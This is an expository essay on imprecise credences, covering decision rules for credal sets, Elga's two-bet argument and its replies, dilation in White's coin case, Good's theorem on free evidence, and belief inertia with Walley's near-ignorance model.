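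## Can someone with imprecise beliefs choose well?

A person with precise credences can choose the option with the highest expected value, but a person with a credal set has a range of expected values for each option. These ranges often overlap, so the person needs another rule for choosing. Adam Elga has argued that no such rule is acceptable, and that a perfectly rational person must therefore have precise credences.

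### Rules for choosing with a credal set

Suppose the owner of the bent coin, whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, can choose a ticket that pays £10 on heads, a ticket that pays £10 on tails, or £4.50 in cash.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | £4.00 | £7.00 |
| Tails ticket | £3.00 | £6.00 |
| Cash | £4.50 | £4.50 |

Someone with a credence of exactly 0.55 in heads would take the heads ticket, which they value at £5.50. For someone with the whole range, the choice depends on the rule:

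- **Worst case:** Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended this rule in 1989. The owner takes the cash.
- **Levi's rule:** An option is permissible if at least one function in the set ranks it at least as high as every other option. The heads ticket is best if the chance of heads is above 0.5, and the tails ticket is best if it is below 0.5, so the owner may take either. The cash is not permissible, because one of the tickets is always worth at least £5.
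- **Unanimity:** Reject an option only if every function ranks the same alternative above it. This is Walley's approach. The owner may take any of the three, since the cash is worth more than the heads ticket if the chance of heads is below 0.45, and more than the tails ticket if it is above 0.55.
- **Status quo:** Keep what you have unless every function favours a change. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this addition to the unanimity rule. An owner who already holds the tails ticket keeps it, and so does one who already holds the cash.

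As Chandler explains in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the unanimity rule permits everything that either the worst-case rule or Levi's rule permits. The worst-case rule also fits the choices that Ellsberg described. But it can be very cautious. Here it selects the cash, even though one ticket or another has a higher expected value than the cash whatever the coin's chance of heads.

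### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) tests such rules with two bets on a claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. A person decides whether to take Bet A, then immediately decides whether to take Bet B.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain when P(H) = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
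| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 |

The person knows from the start that both offers are coming and that their opinion about H will not change between them. They care only about money and value each extra dollar equally. They don't have to take both bets, because someone nearly sure of rain does better with Bet B alone. But if they refuse both, they give up a guaranteed $5, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

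A person with a precise credence p in H will always find at least one of the bets worth taking, because Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and Bet B is worth taking if p is above 0.4. Bet A amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if H is false, or 40 cents for each dollar of prize, and Bet B offers the same terms on H. To turn down both, the person would need a credence of 0.4 or less in H and also in not-H. Those credences would sum to at most 0.8, and the complement rule requires them to sum to 1.

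Suppose the person's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected gain then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. If the person considers the bets one at a time, Levi's rule and the unanimity rule make each bet optional, so the person may refuse both. Someone who sticks with the status quo will refuse both.

Someone can construct bets like Elga's whenever the lower probabilities of H and not-H sum to less than 1, by pricing a ticket on each above its lower probability while keeping the total below the prize. These bets are the counterpart of a Dutch book, which works against people whose buying prices for an event and its negation sum to too much rather than too little.

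Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise that refusing both bets is irrational. He asks readers to imagine someone doing it. He also allows that several credences might be reasonable on the same evidence, as long as each is precise.

### The escapes Elga rejects

One response is to accept the result. Levi thought that a person may rely on one probability function for the first choice and another for the second, and that forbidding this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgements. This keeps his rule intact, but it allows someone who cares only about money to turn down a guaranteed $5.

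Another response is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.45, so the person takes both bets. Elga objects that the person must then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. If the evidence is too weak to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it also seems too weak to justify a price of exactly $45.

People who follow the midpoint rule may also bet in a way that no rational person with precise credences would, a point that Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. For example, suppose a credal set for the colour of a marble contains three functions, each giving a different colour 0.8 and the other two 0.1. Red, blue and yellow each have a midpoint of 0.45, so someone who prices tickets one at a time by this rule will pay £1.35 for three tickets that together return £1. The midpoints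 for an event and its negation always sum to 1, so this is another case in which the complement rule holds and additivity fails.

A person could also let each choice narrow their beliefs. After refusing Bet A, they would drop every function that required them to accept it. Their range would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.8, and they would then take Bet B. But refusing a bet is not evidence of rain. Elga compares this to someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, and who becomes confident of rain just because they picked the poncho.

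The most promising idea is to judge whole plans. The person has four options: take only Bet A, only Bet B, both or neither. Under every function, "both" is worth $5 more than "neither", so Levi's rule and the unanimity rule both exclude "neither". The other three plans remain permissible because "A only" is best if p is below 0.4, "B only" is best if p is above 0.6, and "both" is best in between.

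The difficulty is explaining why a person who has refused Bet A must then take Bet B. Elga considers two explanations. Refusing Bet A might commit the person to a plan, or each refusal might be permissible by itself but the sequence of two refusals might not be. He answers both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A, and in another she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs about rain and the amounts she could win or lose are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that if she may refuse Bet B in one, she may refuse it in the other. He adds that if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors.

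Defenders of "resolute choice", such as the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think people should sometimes stick to a plan even when it no longer serves their desires. The comparison with mirrors seems unfair to them, because a policy of keeping plans would save Sally from losing the $5, and there is no similar reason for never breaking mirrors. Still, once she has refused Bet A, taking Bet B may win or lose money exactly as it would if she had never made a plan. Anyone who defends whole plans has to accept that a past choice can limit what is rational now without changing any outcome the person cares about.

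A related proposal treats imprecise credences as vague. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that this makes it possible to evade Elga's argument. One way to develop the idea is to say that Sally definitely ought to do something if she ought to do it according to every function in her set. She ought to take at least one bet according to every function, so she definitely ought to take at least one, but there is no particular bet she definitely ought to take. If she refuses both, she has definitely made a mistake, but it is indeterminate which refusal was wrong. This view correctly counts refusing both bets as a mistake, but it doesn't help Sally decide about Bet B once she has refused Bet A.

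### Looking ahead

In his original paper, Elga listed the worst-case rule among those that can permit refusing both bets. He withdraws this claim in an erratum, crediting correspondence with Teddy Seidenfeld and a manuscript by the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He had mistakenly assumed that a person considers Bet A without thinking about what they will do next.

*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) works through the case with a range of 0.1 to 0.8. The table shows the lowest expected total for each combination of choices.

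| | Then accepts Bet B | Then refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Has accepted Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Has refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

Someone who follows the worst-case rule will take Bet B if they have taken Bet A, and refuse it if they have refused Bet A. They know this in advance, so when they decide on Bet A, they are in effect choosing between both bets and neither. They take both and get the $5.

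Chandler proves that the worst-case rule never leads to two refusals, whatever the range. If the lower limit for H is above 0.4, a person who refuses Bet A will take Bet B. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing Bet A cannot guarantee an expected gain above zero, while accepting it guarantees at least $5, because the person can always add Bet B. The proof assumes the person is certain they will remember their first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally the second time.

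Sally's case is no objection to this solution, because under the worst-case rule she refuses Bet B whether she has refused Bet A or was never offered it. She takes Bet B only if she already holds Bet A, and Bet B then changes her position by removing the risk of a loss.

Looking ahead does not help someone who follows Levi's rule or the unanimity rule, though. Bet B remains optional after either first choice, so the person cannot predict what they will do. Chandler shows that both rules can allow two refusals even if the person meets all the conditions in his proof.

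The worst-case rule has drawbacks too. Elga points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. It also makes the value of a bet depend on every other unsettled bet the person holds, even if an extra dollar is worth the same to them at every level of wealth. And it sets exact prices. A person with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 will pay at most $10 for a $100 ticket on H and will not sell it for less than $80. These prices reflect the width of the range, but anyone who disliked the exactness of the midpoint rule might still dislike theirs.

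*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of worst-case planning in a small learning system. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that combines ordinary probabilities with sets of hypotheses that have no probabilities attached. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected value. In an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, the agent's greatest shortfall from the best possible policy was smaller than that of conventional learning agents.

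When an observation rules out a course of events, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of the value it would have had there. This helps its later choices fit its original plan, but possibilities that can no longer occur may then affect what it does next. Elga's argument about Sally seems to count against letting them do so. So far, Aryal and colleagues' system handles only simple problems with a finite number of outcomes.

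### Can people predict their own bets?

Mahtani thinks the solution based on looking ahead misdescribes people with imprecise beliefs. Someone might be offered, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. They may hesitate and then decide on a whim. They could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and desires, like a person guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets.

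She argues that such unstable betting is typical of imprecise credences. A person might buy tickets at 50 and 51 cents at ten o'clock, learn that the betting slips have blown away, and refuse the same tickets five minutes later. People like this cannot predict whether they will take Bet B, so they cannot take this into account when deciding about Bet A. On her view, a good rule must allow for unstable betting in general but still explain why refusing both of Elga's bets is irrational. She thinks only the proposals about plans and sequences might do this, and they still face Elga's objections.

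Mahtani's argument also challenges Elga's view. If rational people have precise credences and therefore bet consistently, nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone's betting is unstable. If precise credences do not guarantee consistent betting, they do not explain why a rational person would accept at least one of the bets. Elga could reply that he is describing perfect rationality, which nobody achieves. Mahtani answers that refusing both bets is a mistake in the everyday sense, so a theory of perfect rationality does not explain what is wrong with it.

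Mahtani seems right that the worst-case rule does not explain how ordinary, wavering people avoid refusing both bets. That may not matter to someone who recommends the rule as an ideal. She allows that a person might deliberately settle on a fixed policy for cases that the evidence leaves open, and anyone who reliably follows the worst-case rule can predict their own choices. But they lose the freedom to choose either option, which many defenders of imprecise credences wanted to protect.

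### Is refusing both bets always a mistake?

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. One assumption they question is that a rational series of choices can never be worse, in every outcome, than another available series. They object that it means judging choices in hindsight, which doesn't help someone decide what to do now.

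This is a good point about people who do not know what is coming, since someone who refuses Bet A and then gets a surprise offer of Bet B may regret the first choice without having been irrational. But Elga's bettor knows about both offers, and the $5, before making either choice. A defender of refusal can say that the bettor at least ends up no poorer, unlike the victim of a Dutch book. Still, if someone repeats the offer a hundred times, the bettor may knowingly forgo $500.

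Mahtani reports that Moss describes cases with the same structure in which refusing both bets does not seem irrational, because the person changes their mind in between. Suppose that on Monday someone turns down a bet against rain, spends the week struggling with the same weather charts, and on Friday turns down a bet on rain. They have missed a sure gain, but it would be harsh to call them irrational. Mahtani accepts this, but says that it does not cover offers made seconds apart about a question that nobody would agonise over. To extend Moss's defence to Elga's case, we would have to let people change their minds at will, without new evidence or further thought.

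The same problem arises for people who cannot compare two goods, even when there is no uncertainty. Someone who cannot rank a violin against a painting could lose money by swapping one for the other and back again, like the person with the rain and machine tickets. If the remedy is to remember the first swap rather than to put an exact price on everything, the same remedy may work for imprecise beliefs.

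The parallel with incomparable goods has limits. Elga's bettor cares only about money and can rank every final outcome, so any difficulty in comparing the bets must come from their beliefs. Someone who thinks rational people can compare all goods will also reject the premise that some goods are incomparable. Even if some are, the parallel doesn't explain why an earlier swap should affect a later one. It shows only that this question also arises without credal sets.

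### An argument about the distant future

Elga's paper became the subject of an online debate in July 2026. Vasco Grilo posted a summary, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about using evidence to do as much good as possible. Grilo agreed with Elga and wanted to answer an argument about charity in DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026). The argument starts from the fact that we are unaware of many of the ways our actions could affect the distant future. DiGiovanni concludes that our beliefs about the total value of those effects should be imprecise, and that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer one action to another.

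Evan LaForge replied with the example of a sports match between two unknown teams. LaForge would refuse a bet on either team alone at odds of 2 to 1, but would take bets on both, because the pair guarantees a profit. A person who knows that Bet B is coming should likewise choose among the four plans and rule out taking neither bet. Nobody in the debate disputed this for bets offered together. For bets offered one after the other, LaForge relied on the claim that a rational person does not change their mind without new information, which is close to saying that people should stick to their plans.

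Michael St Jules suggested accepting Bet A to be safe, because accepting it rules out refusing both bets, while refusing it leaves some chance of that. St Jules would ignore the cases where the two choices cannot be compared and decide on those where accepting Bet A is clearly better. Grilo replied with an objection, written by the AI model Claude, that this makes Bet A compulsory when the person's imprecise credence was supposed to leave it optional. St Jules had already said that Bet A is optional when offered alone, but that this situation is different. That seems a fair answer, since Elga himself asks for a stricter rule when both bets are on offer. Ignoring the cases where the choices cannot be compared is the weaker step, and it needs its own defence.

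A commenter called simon, also using Claude, connected the dispute to a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. It uses three conditions on how people choose:

- Only the outcomes of the available plans matter, and not how the choices are arranged.
- People carry out the plans they make.
- People choose in the middle of a problem as they would if the problem started there.

According to simon's account, anyone who meets these conditions in every finite problem acts like someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability function. Defenders of imprecise credences therefore have to reject at least one of the conditions. LaForge's approach relies on people choosing whole plans and carrying them out, so LaForge must reject the principle behind Elga's case of Sally, that people should choose in the middle of a problem as if it started there. People who follow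 the worst-case rule step by step can keep this principle, but in some other problems they cannot trust themselves to carry out the plan that looks best at the start.

The choice of rule matters a lot for decisions with very uncertain long-run effects. Suppose a donation does 10 units of good now, and its later effects have an expected value anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000 units compared with doing nothing. Its total expected value then ranges from −990 to 1,010. Levi's rule and the unanimity rule permit either choice. The worst-case rule forbids the donation, and a person who defaults to the status quo keeps doing whatever they did before. By contrast, a person with precise beliefs should donate if they expect later effects of −5 units, but not if they expect −15.

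LaForge suggested combining projects whose uncertain side effects offset each other. A person might worry that climate policy slows economic growth and that growth harms the climate. If each side effect is smaller than the direct benefit of the other project, supporting both could be better than doing nothing, even if neither is clearly good by itself. This is like taking both of Elga's bets. But Elga's bettor knows exactly how the wins and losses cancel, and people rarely know that about effects centuries from now.

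Jim Buhler, another participant, compared a project whose effects would be enormous but very uncertain to one that seems good on a smaller scale. Someone with a precise credence of 51% that the first project is good might choose it, while someone with imprecise beliefs might prefer the second. Grilo thought the choice would be nearly arbitrary on either view and that research to reduce the uncertainty should come first. The debate over DiGiovanni's argument continued in August, when the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected critiques and responses.

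Buhler also asked why anyone should act on one precise credence if others are equally reasonable. Grilo replied that there is a single correct credence for each body of evidence, which people can only approximate. Elga's argument doesn't establish this, because it allows two people with the same evidence to have different precise credences. One donor may reasonably expect later effects of −5 and another −15. If Elga is right, each must have a definite view about whether to donate, but their views may be opposite without either being mistaken.

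## What happens to imprecise beliefs when evidence arrives

A person with a single probability function P learns by conditioning. If they learn E and nothing more, their new credence in A is P(A and E) / P(E). The standard rule for a credal set conditions each function separately and drops any function that gave E a probability of 0.

Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. A forecaster predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. If a function starts with a probability of r for rain, a forecast of rain changes it to

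0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)).

The range becomes 0.50 to 0.86. If the forecast had been for a dry day, it would have become 0.06 to 0.27. Both changes seem sensible, but credal sets do not always update this well. Some observations widen the range whatever their result, an effect called dilation. Some ranges stay the same however much evidence arrives, a problem called belief inertia.

### White's coin

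Roger White described the best-known case of dilation in 2010. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, but a friend knows whether it is true. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes "X" on one side and "not-X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. You see the coin land with "X" up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

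Before the toss, every function in your credal set gives heads a probability of 1/2, but the probability x of X can be anything from 0 to 1. The coin shows "X" if X is true and it lands heads, or if X is false and it lands tails. So

P("X" up) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

P(heads, given "X" up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Your credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1. If "not-X" had come up, each function would have given heads a probability of 1 − x, so the range would again have been 0 to 1.

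It seems odd that the observation affects your credence in heads. Joyce replies that it is relevant evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in X should become 0.9 confident of heads on seeing "X", and the observation leaves credence in heads unchanged only if credence in X is exactly 1/2. Smith objects that Joyce explains how the model produces this result without showing that it is correct. A person with no evidence about X seems to learn nothing about heads from seeing "X", and Dempster's rule keeps their belief in heads at 0.5.

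But Dempster's rule changes the belief in X instead. If the coin lands with "X" facing up, it landed heads if and only if X is true, so the person's belief of 0.5 in heads becomes a belief of 0.5 in X. Their belief in X was 0 before the toss and would have risen to 0.5 whichever side came up. Tossing a fair coin has moved them from complete ignorance about X to even odds, which seems at least as strange as dilation.

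Repeated tosses also support Joyce. If the friend tosses the same coin 100 times, someone who always bets on heads will win about half the bets, so a credence of 0.5 suits that policy. But someone who bets on heads only when "X" is up will win every bet if X is true and lose every bet if it is false.

In 2014, the philosophers Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler also tried to make dilation less mysterious by pointing out that it cannot happen if the person knows the two events are independent. In White's case, heads and "X up" are independent only under functions with x = 1/2, so the observation was never irrelevant to heads across the whole credal set.

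Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggested in 2015 that dilation seems strange because people have poor intuitions about evidence of the form "A if and only if B", even when their credences are precise. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that a train is late and 0.3 that a meeting is cancelled, and treats the two as independent. They then learn that both are true or neither is. The probability of both was 0.12 and of neither 0.42, so their credence in each falls to 0.12/0.54, or about 0.22. Few people would expect it to fall below both starting values.

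*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives an example that makes dilation look more natural. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, are in a clinical trial, and a fair lottery decides which of them gets treatment I and which gets II. Before the lottery, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, because their situations are the same. Afterwards, it depends on which treatment is better, and if nobody knows that, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, Raiffa's coin gives a bettor on Ellsberg's urn an exact 1/3 chance of winning before the toss. After the toss, the bettor holds a bet on one particular colour, and the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

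In these cases the initial precision comes from a lottery or a coin, not from knowledge about the treatments or the marbles, so it seems reasonable to lose that precision once the result is known. The loss also confirms that the width of a range does not measure the amount of evidence.

### The reflection principle

White objects mainly that dilation violates the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. The principle requires a person's present credence to equal the expected value of their future credence. You know before the toss that your credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, whichever side comes up. White concludes that your credence should already have that range, so starting with exactly 0.5 is irrational.

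Each function in the set satisfies the principle, though.

| Probability of X | Heads, if "X" is up | Heads, if "not-X" is up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The principle seems to fail only if we compare the two future ranges and ignore the probability functions that produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Joyce and others, replies to White that the two future credal sets are different even though they give heads the same range. The initial state was not fully precise either, since the probability of "heads and 'X' up" was x/2, which ranges from 0 to 1/2.

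In Levi's comparison with groups, several people with different precise credences in X all start with 0.5 in heads and then disagree after seeing "X", although none of them has made a mistake. This seems a good answer to White, because defenders of credal sets already deny that a range captures the whole of a belief. But it does not help someone whose decisions depend only on the ends of the range.

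### Can free evidence do harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with precise credences. If a person has a credence of 0.4 in rain, a bet that gains £10 if it rains and loses £10 if it does not has an expected value of −£2, so they would decline it. But suppose they can first hear a forecaster who predicts rain on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. They can then bet only when the forecast is for rain, which gains £10 with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and loses £10 with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, for an expected gain of £2.

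A person who looks at the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it, and will change that choice only if they expect to do better. They therefore do at least as well by looking as by not looking, averaged over the possible results.

This theorem can fail when beliefs dilate. Suppose you can choose between £4 in cash and a ticket that pays £10 if White's coin landed heads. Before seeing the coin, you value the ticket at £5 and would choose it. After seeing either side, its expected value ranges from £0 to £10, so under the worst-case rule you take the cash. Beforehand, every function in your set gives an expected value of £4 if you look and £5 if you don't. You would therefore pay up to £1 not to look, even though the evidence is free. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld told Good about an example of dilation after he published his theorem, and he mentioned it in a 1974 paper,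 *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*.

The harm depends on the decision rule. Levi's rule and the unanimity rule permit either the ticket or the cash after you look, so they allow you to do worse but do not force you to. Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that Good's result in some sense partly holds for imprecise beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The theorem certainly holds for each function separately. The plan "look, then take the ticket anyway" is also worth £5 under every function, but a person who follows the worst-case rule cannot count on carrying it out. The same problem with plans arose for Elga's bets.

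### Three prisoners and three rules

Gong and Meng, whose article appeared in a journal in 2021, trace dilation to missing information about how the evidence is related to the claim. They compare three ways of updating:

- The **generalised Bayes rule** conditions each function separately.
- **Dempster's rule** finds the new upper probability of A by dividing the highest probability of "A and E" by the highest probability of E.
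- The **geometric rule** finds the new lower probability by dividing the lowest probability of "A and E" by the lowest probability of E.

Three prisoners, A, B and C, are awaiting execution, but one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is the one to be paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named either B or C. Writing d for the unknown probability that the guard would then name B,

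P(A lives, given that the guard names B) = d / (1 + d).

This ranges from 0 to 1/2 as d goes from 0 to 1.

| Rule | A's chance if the guard names B | A's chance if the guard names C |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 |

A's chance was 1/3 before the guard spoke, so the first rule produces dilation. The other two rules give precise answers, but using either amounts to assuming something impossible. Whether the guard names B or C, Dempster's rule gives the answer for a guard who was certain to give that name, but a guard can't be certain to name B and also certain to name C.

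An onlooker who followed Dempster's rule would also lose money. Before the guard speaks, they would sell a £1 ticket on A's survival for 35p. They would then buy one for 48p whichever name they heard, losing 13p. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule never causes this kind of sure loss, but its ranges are at least as wide as those of the other two rules.

A wide range of probabilities can still allow a clear decision. If A could swap identities with C after the guard names B, A should swap, because under every function C's chance of parole is at least 1/2 and A's is at most 1/2. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host opens one that hides no prize.

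Gong and Meng think the meaning of the range determines how worrying dilation is. If the range estimates some true probability, an observation that is bound to widen it is unwelcome. If its ends are buying and selling prices, dilation only means that the person will accept fewer bets.

### What else could you have learned?

Gong and Meng also discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman that has the same structure as White's coin. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. We know nothing about either fighter's chances. A witness then tells us that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness saw both results and could equally well have reported that they did not match, it makes sense to allow any probability that the boxer won. If the witness has discovered that the coin determines who wins the fight, the probability should be 1/2, which is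 the result Dempster's rule gives. White's coin resembles the first case, because it could have landed the other way up.

Shafer made a general version of this point in 1985 and returned to it in his comment on Gong and Meng's article. He holds that conditioning on E is legitimate only if a protocol specifies what the person might learn at each stage, and E is one of those things. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order have eight possible histories, which can be grouped into 256 events. But the person can reach only 15 stages, which are the start and the points after one, two or three particular answers. "Exactly two answers were yes" is one of the 256 events, but it can never be all that the person has learned.

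Bayesians usually reply that people should condition on everything they learn, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer answers that this requires a probability model of the whole learning process, which people often cannot provide. He concludes that updating rules are limited tools, and that we also need ways to assess evidence nobody expected.

Precise believers have this problem too. To get a single answer about the prisoners, they need a probability for the guard's choice between B and C. A value of 1/2 gives 1/3 for A's survival, but nothing in the story supports that value. Dilation at least makes it obvious that this information is missing.

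### Beliefs that never move

Belief inertia affects people who start with the whole range from 0 to 1. Rinard imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. You know nothing about which is true, so on the view she criticises, your credence in "all green" ranges from 0 to 1. You then draw marbles, replacing each one, and they are all green. Each green draw multiplies the odds on "all green" by ten, so a function that starts with probability h gives, after n draws,

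h / (h + (1 − h)/10ⁿ).

| Initial probability of "all green" | After 3 green draws | After 6 green draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Every function with a starting value strictly between 0 and 1 moves towards the truth. But for any number of draws, the set contains some function that started low enough to still be near 0, so the range never narrows, even if the set excludes starting values of 0 and 1. Rinard points out that after four billion green draws, you still could not say that "all green" was more likely than not.

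Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance will remain completely ignorant, and thought it unreasonable to expect such models to be useful in practice. Rinard concludes that it is never rational for a belief to span the full range of probabilities. Her conclusion is a problem for the view that a credal set should contain every probability function the evidence leaves open, because a lack of evidence doesn't rule out the functions that change least in response to new evidence.

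A narrower range solves the problem in this example. If the initial credence runs from 0.01 to 0.99, the lower limit rises to 0.91 after three green draws. If the lower limit starts at one in a billion instead, it is still only about one in a million after three green draws, but reaches 0.999 after twelve. The initial lower limit therefore matters a lot in small samples but hardly at all in large ones.

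### Rules for the whole set

Another approach is to change the updating rule. The usual rules for coherence and learning were designed for single probability functions, and defenders of credal sets tend to apply them to each function separately. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) instead proposes constraints on the set as a whole to solve two problems, belief inertia and violations of reflection.

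The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible rule that goes beyond updating each function separately, which is to remove functions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Suppose we remove every function that gave the observed draws less than 5% of the highest probability any function gave them. In Rinard's urn example, the probability of "all green" initially ranges from 0 to 1. No functions are removed after one green draw, but the lower limit rises to 0.81 after two and 0.98 after three.

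This version of the rule doesn't help with White's coin, because every function gave "X up" the same probability of 1/2. It also needs a cutoff, and there is no particular reason to choose 5% over 4%. Finally, it loses the guarantee against sure loss, which is the main advantage of updating each function separately, so its defenders would have to show in some other way that it avoids sure loss.

### Learning from near-ignorance

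Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Walley's near-ignorance model for a coin of unknown bias shows how a set can start with almost no opinion and still learn. It contains every Beta(a, b) distribution in which a and b are positive and sum to a fixed number s. After k heads in n tosses, each of these gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + a)/(n + s). Since a can be anything between 0 and s, the lower and upper probabilities are

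k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

Before any tosses, the range for the probability of heads is 0 to 1. With s = 2, it narrows to 0.50 to 0.67 after 6 heads in 10 tosses, and to 0.59 to 0.61 after 60 heads in 100. After n tosses, the lower probabilities of heads and tails sum to n/(n + s), which is 0 at the start, 0.83 after 10 tosses and 0.98 after 100. The sum approaches 1, the value the complement rule requires.

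Learning is possible with this set because none of its functions takes much evidence to change. A function that initially gives heads a probability of only 0.001 gives it 0.33 after a single head. With Rinard's urn, there is no limit on how many draws a function may need before its probability changes substantially, whereas in Walley's model s sets a limit.

The model also avoids some of the problems that arise when the same outcomes can be listed in different ways. Suppose 6 of 10 marbles drawn from a bag are blue and the rest are yellow. A uniform prior gives blue a probability of 7/12 on the next draw if we list only blue and yellow, but 7/13 if we list light and dark yellow separately. Walley's version for several outcomes gives blue a range from 0.50 to 0.67 with either list, as long as s stays the same.

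### Why two?

The choice of s makes a large difference when there is little evidence.

| s | 6 heads in 10 tosses | 60 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

One argument for s = 2 is that the resulting range includes the estimates from several priors that statisticians commonly use when they know little. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the uniform prior gives 0.58, and Beta(1/2, 1/2), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended, gives 0.59. Since s is also the number of tosses it takes to halve the initial range, we can ask whether two should be enough. But neither consideration favours 2 over 1.9 or 2.1.

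Choosing a value for s brings back some of the arbitrariness that credal sets were supposed to avoid. A defender can point out that the range for s = 2 already contains the ranges for all smaller values, so the choice only sets an upper limit on stubbornness. The set also leaves open whether heads or tails is more likely on the first toss, while a single probability favors one of them unless it is 0.5. But the limit cannot come from the evidence, because a person who has seen no tosses has no evidence about how quickly to learn from them. Without any limit, the range would stay at 0 to 1 however many tosses the person saw.

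Peirce's bag of beans shows why some such commitment is unavoidable. Someone who treats every sequence of colours as equally likely never learns from the draws, and no finite series of draws can refute them. To learn from experience, a believer has to rule out that attitude before drawing any beans, or at least keep it from permanently influencing their beliefs. Precise believers do this when they choose a prior, and imprecise believers do so when they choose s.
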